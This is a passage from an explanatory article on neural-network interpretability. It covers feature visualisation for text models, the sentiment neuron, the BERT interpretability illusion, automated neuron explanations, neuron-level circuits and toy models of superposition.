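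Only Gumbel-softmax beat the corpus search, although the other three methods use the same gradients. The advantage of Gumbel-softmax was highly significant for both GRUs (t = −23.5 for the visual one and −33.6 for the language one). The table gives three examples, with activations in brackets. The spelling mistakes come from the model's dictionary.

| Target neuron | Corpus search | Gumbel-softmax |
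|---|---|---|
| Visual, number 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Language, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| Language, "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |

The "race" neuron responds to words about both horse racing and motorcycle racing, but the corpus search found only horse racing. Five consecutive words from a real caption are unlikely to mention both sports, while an optimised text can combine them. Constructed images have the same advantage over photographs.

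Captions are mostly grammatical, so the top results of a corpus search contain words like "a" and "and" whether or not the neuron responds to them. The optimised texts for the visual GRU rarely contained such words, which suggests that it ignores them. Some of the optimised texts for the language GRU had such words in the right place, such as "under an" just before the predicted word "umbrella".

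These results are encouraging, but the targets were fairly easy. Each neuron in the language GRU's projection layer is the score for one possible next word, so the researchers knew its meaning in advance. They did not know this for neurons in the hidden layers, where single neurons quickly reached their maximum value. The researchers therefore optimised the average activation of groups of hidden neurons, and Gumbel-softmax beat the corpus search there too. They judged every text by the activation it produced and did not test whether people could tell from the text what the neuron detects.

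### The same method on BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once, so an activation at one position can depend on words on either side. Bäuerle and Wexler's results were unpredictable when they applied Gumbel-softmax to its neurons. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. The activation often ended lower than it started, although a method that can change the words freely should at least match its starting point. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. The method did better when it could change only one word, but it still sometimes failed. They describe individual runs and give no success rates, so it is hard to say how often the method worked.

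They traced one failure to annealing. Only one word was free to change, so they could test every token in the vocabulary at that position, and they found that "hands" activated the neuron most. During the search, however, "hands" had a very low weight. As the temperature fell, the method ruled out tokens until only the word endings "pile", "gas" and "gles" were left, none of which activated the neuron strongly. The search had moved away from the best token early, as it did with "hat" in the toy run.

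In another case the word "for" produced a high activation, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, and none of them was among the thirty most activating words. Gradient ascent works well when the activation rises gradually towards its peak, but here the peak was isolated. The shape of the embedding space may be part of the reason. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether the space around each token is a smooth surface with little curvature. In all four language models it examined, it found tokens that failed this test.

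It isn't clear why the method worked on Imaginet but not on BERT, and neither study separates two possible explanations. Bäuerle and Wexler point out that BERT is much more complex. The targets also differed, since Poerner and colleagues maximised output scores and groups of neurons, while Bäuerle and Wexler maximised single neurons inside the network.

A recent experiment on a larger model had a similar problem, although its target was not a neuron. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed the language model Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone by searching for the prompt that made the numbers most probable. A method based on Gumbel-softmax reduced the loss, which measures how improbable the numbers are, from 0.523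 with no prompt to 0.452, compared with 0.410 for the true instruction. But the prompts it found were gibberish, and none of those from its 20 runs named the animal.

Hu and colleagues had much more success when they optimised free vectors, asked the model to state its instructions in words, and kept the answers that gave the lowest loss. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the vectors contained the right information and the difficulty was in turning them into tokens. The method works only if the model can describe its prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could describe a vector optimised for a single neuron.

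*Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) avoids the conversion by keeping the text in real tokens and using the gradient only to find candidate replacements.

### Recovering a sentence from a whole layer

Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they reconstructed the activations of a whole layer. They fed a sentence into BERT and saved one layer's activations. They then started from a random sentence of the same length and used the same method to make its activations as close as possible to the saved ones. This recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. From some layers it produced words with related meanings, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites".

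Successful reconstruction can't show which kind of code a network uses. These results fit the idea that BERT uses distributed representations, since the whole layer would then identify the sentence while a single neuron revealed little. But the whole layer would also identify the sentence if every neuron had one clear meaning. In the earlier table of chimpanzees, gorillas, onions and bicycles, the concept can be recovered from the values of all four neurons in either code.

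*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that read from left to right, as most large language models do. It proves that, under standard conditions, any two different texts almost surely give different final vectors, and that training preserves this property. The proof relies on the smoothness of the network's components and assumes nothing about how the network stores concepts, so a network can preserve its whole input under either kind of code. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

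Reconstruction is also an easier search problem than maximising a neuron's activation, because an exact solution is certain to exist and each position has a whole vector to match. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token texts from the last layer of GPT-2's smallest version. They optimised one embedding at a time, then tried the nearest real tokens until one reproduced the saved activations. They recovered 66.9% of texts exactly when they considered up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% when they considered up to 10,000 and doubled the number of optimisation steps. Matching the saved activations confirmed that they had the right token, but someone maximising a neuron's activation has no such check because the highest possible activation is unknown.

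Bäuerle and Wexler found that the reconstruction in BERT lost "for", "and" and commas in relatively early layers, and took this as a sign that these words matter less to the meaning. Słowikowski and Majewski also had most trouble with common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. They think this is because the embeddings of common words are crowded together, so a tiny error leads to the wrong token. Some of the losses in BERT may have the same cause.

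Another experiment by Bäuerle and Wexler is more relevant to distributed coding. They trained a linear classifier to separate BERT's activations for "he" from those for "she", which gave them a direction in the layer's activation space. They then moved the activation of one pronoun along this direction and reconstructed the sentence. In their example, another word changed from "her" to "his", although they had not altered its activation. This is some evidence that a combination of neurons represents gender, but the results were not fully reproducible.

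The reconstructions show that Gumbel-softmax can work on BERT, so the difficulty has something to do with maximising single neurons. This could be because the neurons mix many concepts, or because they respond so narrowly that the search misses the right word.

### Why blurring and jitter do not carry over

Image researchers suppress noise with blurring and small random transformations, and neither has a direct counterpart in text. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours, whereas neighbouring words are seldom so alike. In "the dog slept", the average of the embeddings for "dog" and "slept" does not correspond to a word, and a sentence in which every word resembled the next would be less natural. The Fourier coordinates in *Feature Visualization* depend on the same similarity between neighbours, so they don't carry over to text either.

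Jitter works because a small shift or rotation leaves the content of a picture intact. No small change to a text preserves its content as reliably. Adding a word at the start shifts the rest of the text, but it also adds content that may affect everything after it. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning, but a neuron that detects the exact word may no longer activate. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

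The closest substitute is a learned prior. A language model's cross-entropy on a text measures how natural the text is. It is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so lower values mean more fluent text. Subtracting λ times the cross-entropy from the activation, where λ is a weight, gives the same kind of objective as the penalties for images. But this doesn't create intermediate steps between words, and it can make the search worse. When Hu and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their Gumbel-softmax method, the prompts became much more fluent, but none of them named the animal, and the loss rose to 0.558, worse than with no prompt at all.

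### Context and position

Because of attention, the best token at one position depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a neuron responds to the phrase "hot dog" but to neither word alone. Changing one word to "hot" doesn't activate the neuron unless "dog" already follows it, so a search that judges each change separately may never find the phrase. Thompson and colleagues measured how much individual tokens mattered for three neurons in the language model Pythia-12B. The neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the text, while those in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier context. For neurons in later layers, the search may therefore have to find several distant words at once.

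Even a neuron with a very simple meaning can be hard to optimise. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that the largest OPT language model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 neurons that each detect a group of one to five tokens, usually forms of the same word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". OPT uses ReLU, so whenever such a neuron is inactive, its activation and gradient are both zero, and the gradient gives the search no direction to move in. Maximising the weighted sum before the ReLU would restore a gradient, though it could still produce a blend of words. A failed search is therefore not good evidence that a neuron lacks a clear meaning. A corpus search would find these neurons' tokens easily, as long as the corpus contained them.

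Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond mainly to position. Some are active only within certain ranges of positions, regardless of what the text says. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons together cover every position the model can read. If a researcher fixes the length of the text and measures such a neuron at the last token, its activation will depend on the length and hardly at all on the words. The optimiser will still return a text, and the researcher may look for a theme in it. Testing the neuron on a few random texts of the same length would reveal the mistake.

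## Do single neurons in language models stand for concepts?

Some neurons do, in that they respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and even the clearest examples are rarely the only place where the model stores the concept.

To say that a neuron stands for French could mean any of three things:

- It responds to French, so it activates on French text.
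- It responds only to French, so it stays inactive on everything else.
- It is the only carrier of French, so no other part of the model records which language the text is in.

For a neuron that responds to French, feature visualisation depends most on whether the neuron responds only to French. If it also responds to chemical formulas, the optimised text may contain chemistry, or a mixture of chemistry and French. The optimised text can still accurately show what this neuron responds to even if other neurons also represent French.

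A neuron may also respond to a concept without affecting what the model does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. A neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing the activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

### A neuron for sentiment

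*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the best-known candidate. The team trained an LSTM, an older design similar to the GRUs described earlier, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 neurons, and its training data had no labels for sentiment. When the team then trained a linear classifier on the final vector to separate positive reviews from negative ones, they found one neuron that closely tracked sentiment. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

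The neuron also influences the text the network generates. The network produced favourable reviews when the neuron's value was fixed at 1 and unfavourable ones when it was fixed at −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews still contained a positive sentence.

Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap between the two scores that this one neuron carries almost all of the network's information about sentiment, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) repeated the claim. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the gap would be just as small if the other neurons duplicated the information. Donnelly and Roegiest tested for this duplication in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by removing the neuron and training the classifier on the rest. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

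| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron only | All but the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

Removing the neuron from the classifier made almost no difference. The two researchers also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each with 100 neurons picked at random, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron. So the neuron responds strongly to sentiment, but other neurons carry information about it too. The researchers didn't remove the neuron from the network itself, so we don't know how the network would write without it.

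The neuron's role is also less clear than its name suggests. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 92% to 52%. The final vector seems to reflect the last few words more than the review as a whole. Both teams examined the neuron only on reviews, so neither tested whether it responds to anything besides sentiment.

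*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment in later language models. A direction can combine many neurons, so this result could hold even if no single neuron stands for sentiment.

### The interpretability illusion

A short list of dataset examples can make a neuron appear to respond to only one thing when it doesn't. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, people pulled things out of briefcases, pockets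 and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responded to a single pattern.

The team then labelled lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing whether a list showed top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, so by this test single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of neurons.

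Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, which makes them form clusters. The ten sentences that score highest along any direction come from the outer edge of the cloud, and neighbours on that edge tend to be alike whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space and so has its own edge. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

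Some neurons did track how often particular tokens appeared. The team sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more common from the lowest-activation group to the highest in all four collections, or steadily less common in all four. Chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time in a single collection, and far less often in all four.

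These neurons were the coordinates of the last layer's output at a special token that BERT adds to the start of each text. They were not activations inside a feed-forward block, where the non-linear function gives some reason to expect individual axes to be meaningful. It is therefore not very surprising that they did no better than random directions, and feed-forward neurons might do better.

Feed-forward neurons can still produce the same illusion. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia language model that activates on many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens for the texts that activated it most, 16 of the top 20 contained the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 texts would have concluded that the neuron detects this fragment.

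Searching more text doesn't help if it is more of the same kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling a neuron as choosing, from a list C of concepts, the one that agrees best with the neuron on n sample inputs. If agreement means the share of inputs on which the two match, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen concept is within

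2 √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of the best concept on the list. With 10,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, that is about five percentage points. However, the guarantee holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample. A million questions from Quora would give a reliable label for Quora and no assurance about novels. The experiments by Yan and colleagues are on vision models, but this part of the argument applies to any kind of input.

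Some neurons may be safer to interpret than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token probably do so in any context. The top examples for the neurons it studied came from at least two kinds of text, which supports this weakly.

### Starting from the concept

Gurnee and colleagues instead started with a feature, such as "this text is in French", and looked for the neurons that predict it. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the neuron that best separates texts with the feature from texts without it. They probed the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features.

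They looked in early layers for neurons that detect 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many that activated on the whole term but not on other phrases containing just one of its words. On a wider range of text, though, these neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases.

A language model can identify a term by combining several neurons, even if none of them responds only to that term. Gurnee and colleagues describe three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", each with its own set of unrelated triggers. Some of those triggers activate a neuron more strongly than "social security" does, but the sum of the three activations separates the term almost perfectly from all the other text they examined.

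For example, suppose "social security" activates each of three neurons at 3, while every other phrase activates at most one of them, and each neuron's highest activation is 5. The sum of the three activations is then 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for any other phrase. Feature visualisation would return "social security" for the sum, but an unrelated phrase for any single neuron.

The team regards this as superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise.

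The middle layers had better candidates for neurons with a single meaning. Several seemed to respond to the general context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron activated on the keyword "return" only in Go, although many programming languages have that keyword.

To test whether the model uses such neurons, the researchers set one to zero and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. Without the French neuron, the smallest model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average, and its loss on other text hardly changed. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so other neurons in the largest probably carry much of the same information.

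Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the French neuron responds only to French. It also activates on French names in English text, which could count as an exception or as part of the concept. It might have another, very rare trigger that only a search through billions of tokens would reveal.

Rare triggers are easy to miss because test collections contain a much higher proportion of the target feature than ordinary text does. Suppose a neuron activates on every token in a paper's title and on 0.2% of all other tokens. In a test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it makes two mistakes and looks almost perfect. If only one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, a million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 title tokens and about 2,000 others that activate the neuron, so about two thirds of its activations are outside titles. The team found a neuron that scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector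 of paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

A broader label, "headings", corrects the interpretation here. The team also averaged another neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary, and the results suggested that the neuron responds to Canada. It had previously looked like a detector of hockey players.

### Descriptions written by GPT-4

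Probing requires someone to think of the concept first. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, let the language model GPT-4 propose concepts for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which the neuron is active and writes a short description of what activates it.
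2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets the description and another excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activations.
3. Score. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. A later audit, described below, puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%.

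The share of neurons with a clear meaning may be higher than 0.3%. A description can score badly because the neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron responds to something people have no word for, or because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, and stronger models got higher average scores, so some of the low scores are due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

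A high score isn't conclusive either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score comes from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Descriptions that are too broad can therefore score very well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", which someone might describe as responding to "stop".

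Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the best in the collection. To check whether the neurons responded to their concepts, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the descriptions. The neurons activated on 64% of them. To check whether the neurons responded only to their concepts, the team collected passages that activated them, and the descriptions covered 50% of these passages. For instance, a neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero on a measure that combined both tests, so the descriptions were much better than chance.

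The same team tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. In their example, the model completes "The year after 2000 is", and the researcher saves the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years. The model then processes "The year after 2023 is" with the saved activation in place of the real one. If the neuron determines which year the model works with, the answer should change to 2001.

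On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than changing neurons chosen at random. Changing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, but it took hundreds of them. The team found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. This is good evidence that these concepts are not represented by single neurons alone. It is weaker evidence about what single neurons respond to, because changing a neuron that responds to years would also not be enough if twenty others still represented the old year.

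Newer methods give a neuron more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) produces several descriptions for each neuron and measures how much they differ. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions include quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The paper concludes that individual units often cover very diverse concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into groups with similar meanings, describes each group, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the neuron. The revised descriptions predict activations significantly better than descriptions written in one pass.

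A set of descriptions has an advantage over a single description because it can cover more cases. The number of meanings also depends on how finely one divides them. Gurnee and colleagues note that text in capital letters could be one feature or several, such as abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Optimising a vector for each neuron

Baeumel and colleagues applied feature visualisation to BERT on a larger scale and called it feature textualisation. They optimised a single token between BERT's usual start and end markers. The optimiser could give each word any weight, as in one of the methods that Poerner and colleagues tested. It did not push the input towards real words, unlike in the Gumbel-softmax experiments. They ran 5,000 steps for each of 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's twelve layers. They also tried every word in the vocabulary to find which one activated each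 neuron most.

The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, and the best single words produced 1.28, about 3% of that. The vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings, so length doesn't explain the difference. The vectors also didn't resemble word embeddings. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, which doesn't indicate a shared meaning, since about half the vocabulary has a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 to the word "sofa". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the one that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words.

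The 3% figure doesn't establish this. A neuron with an activation of 1.28 for "hat" and zero for every other word would detect "hat" perfectly, even if a vector that no text can produce gave it an activation of 42.5. To find out whether a neuron encodes a word, one would compare its activation for the best word with its activations for other words, not for an impossible input.

The low similarity doesn't establish it either, because the vectors may be adversarial, as Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge. They used no regularisation, and the bell-pepper image shows that unregularised optimisation can produce noise even when the target has a known meaning. The experiment also used isolated words, so it could not detect neurons that respond to phrases or the general context.

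The team then asked how many neurons it takes to encode a word. They fed 100 words into BERT, each one alone, and selected the k neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum. Then they optimised a vector to maximise the group's average activation and checked whether the original word was the nearest word to that vector.

| Neurons in group | Original word is nearest | Average activation, optimised vector | Average activation, original word |
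|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.94 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 48% | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 67% | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| 450 | 65% | 1.16 | 0.69 |

They suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. But they chose each cluster because the word activated it, so recovering the word from the cluster is partly circular. They acknowledge that the selection may seem circular, and a simple model shows how much it could matter.

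Suppose every neuron computed a weighted sum of the 768 embedding coordinates with random weights, so that no neuron had anything to do with words. The k neurons that a word activates most are those whose weights happen to point slightly towards its embedding. In the sum of their weights, the random parts largely cancel and the shared part adds up. The optimised vector points along this sum, and its cosine similarity to the word is about

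1 / √(1 + 768 / (k m²)),

where m is how far the chosen neurons' average activation lies above the average of the whole pool, in standard deviations.

The answer depends on the size of the pool from which the groups were chosen. BERT has 9,216 of these neurons (768 in each of twelve layers), and Baeumel and colleagues do not make clear whether they chose from all of them or from the 924 in their sample. A group of 250 is 2.7% of the larger pool and 27% of the smaller one, which in the random model gives similarities of about 0.80 and 0.57 respectively. If the other 30,000 words were also placed at random, the closest would have a similarity of only about 0.15, so the original word would almost always be nearest.

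The calculation means that recovering a word doesn't show that the chosen neurons encode it, even though BERT is not a random linear network and the real similarity for groups of 250 was only 0.21. Repeating the experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights would show how much of the 67% comes from the selection alone.

The failure with ten neurons is also hard to interpret, because in the random model ten are enough to recover the word. Adversarial vectors could explain the failure. For groups of ten, the optimised vector produced eight times the activation of the original word, but for groups of 250 it produced only twice the activation. A vector that must activate 250 neurons at once can depend less on the quirks of any one of them. The words may have become easier to recover for this reason, and not because BERT needs 250 neurons to store a word.

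### Which coordinates to study

The neurons in feature textualisation were coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. In the earlier notation, these are the entries of n W_out, not the entries of n, which are the outputs of the non-linear function. Recent work suggests that this choice matters a great deal.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The behaviour was verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all units outside it with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

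faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. It is m_full in the intact model, m_circuit when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and m_none when no unit does. If these values are 4, 3.6 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

Circuits built from the entries of n were about 100 times smaller than those built from the entries of n W_out. After Arora and colleagues also improved how they picked the important neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness. Replacing those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference, so as a group they were nearly the only feed-forward neurons that carried this information. Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's latents (the directions it learns) were no smaller. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because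 they believed that neurons could not give small circuits.

The team also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

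These results show that the model uses individual neurons, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. The verb test used sentences built from a few templates, so it wouldn't reveal whether a neuron also responds to German or to football scores. A neuron's description also doesn't always match its role. The group that leads the model to say "Austin" includes a neuron described as "words ending in 'un'". Even a successful visualisation of that neuron might show only such words, and not that the neuron helps the model name the capital of Texas.

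## Why would a network spread concepts over many neurons?

The leading explanation is that a network has more features to store than it has neurons. It can store the extra ones by letting features share neurons, which causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time. But a concept can also span several neurons because it has several parts, or because nothing in the network ties features to particular neurons. Feature visualisation works well when a concept is spread out because it has several parts, but poorly when features share neurons.

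### Composition and superposition

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 definition of a distributed representation covers two quite different codes. Olah's *Distributed Representations* calls them composition and superposition, and compares them using Thorpe's 1989 example, in which a network has to represent four shapes, each in four colours.

| Code | Neurons | What one neuron stands for |
|---|---|---|
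| Local | 16 | One coloured shape, such as "green square" |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing in particular (the four together spell a number from 0 to 15) |

Feature visualisation still works on the compositional code because each neuron has a clear meaning. In the dense code, which is the most extreme form of superposition, each neuron is active for eight of the sixteen objects, and if the numbering is arbitrary, those eight have nothing in common.

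The two codes trade off because they use the same limited set of activity patterns. Four neurons that are each either on or off have 16 possible patterns. If the neurons stand for four features that combine freely, the combinations use all 16. If each pattern stands for a different object instead, the neurons can represent 16 objects, but no pattern is left for two objects at once.

A compromise is possible when most combinations of features are rare, because the patterns that would represent them can represent other features instead. In one of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B are active together for green, and D and E for square. Each neuron also responds to other colours or shapes, so only the sum A + B means green.

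### A toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition by using networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

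Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is W_i · W_j, which is how much feature j leaks into the reconstruction of feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference. Training minimises

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. The network could use the number for the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it could store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the reconstruction is exactly (0.7, 0). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.3 and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong by 0.4.

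If each feature is active with probability p, the average error is p/3 − p²/4 for the dedicated number and p²/3 for the shared one.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error, dedicated | Error, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing gives the smaller error once p falls below 4/7, or about 57%. Dedicating the number to one feature loses the second feature every time it occurs, while sharing causes errors only when both occur together, which is much less common for rare features.

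The ReLU is essential. For x₁ = 0.7, the second feature's reconstruction is −0.7 before the ReLU, which changes it to the correct value, zero. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, their networks kept only the m most important features, however sparse the data were.

Elhage and colleagues studied a ReLU network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a small negative bias b removes much of the positive interference.

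Larger toy models also formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a full mathematical description of the geometry in this model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, but were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

The number of features that fit depends mostly on how rare they are. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in m dimensions grows exponentially with m, but a network also has to recover the features when several are active. Elhage and colleagues account for this and derive a limit on the number of features, n, that is proportional to m/(p log(1/p)), where p is the probability that a feature is active. Making features a hundred times rarer, from active in one input in 10 to one in 1,000, raises this limit about 33-fold.

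Many features of text are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of their own team, whose names probably make up far less than one token in a million. A model that dedicated a neuron to each such person would leave most of its neurons inactive almost all the time.

The toy data were sparse by design, so the experiments show that training can produce superposition, but they don't measure how much of it a language model contains. Gurnee and colleagues found three "social security" neurons in a real model. These fit the theory well, because each responded to several unrelated phrases and only the sum of their activations distinguished the term.

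### What the optimiser finds

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features as directions of length 1:

a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.8, −0.6).

Each feature is either absent or present at full strength, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The table shows the activations different units would have.

| Unit | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
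| Neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Projection on a | 1 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Read-out (0.625, 0.833) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximising neuron 1 produces an input that contains both features, and nothing in it indicates that they are separate. Neuron 2's optimised input contains only a, so the neuron looks like a clean detector of a, but it outputs zero when b is also present.

Optimising an input for the exact direction in which the network stores a still produces a mixture of the two features. The projection on a, which is the dot product of the activations with a, is 1 when a is present alone and 1.28 when both features are present, so the mixture scores higher.

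The read-out (0.625, 0.833) isolates a because it is at right angles to b, so adding b to the input doesn't change the reading. But finding this read-out requires knowing b as well as a. In a real layer, a researcher would have to know every feature that overlaps with the target.

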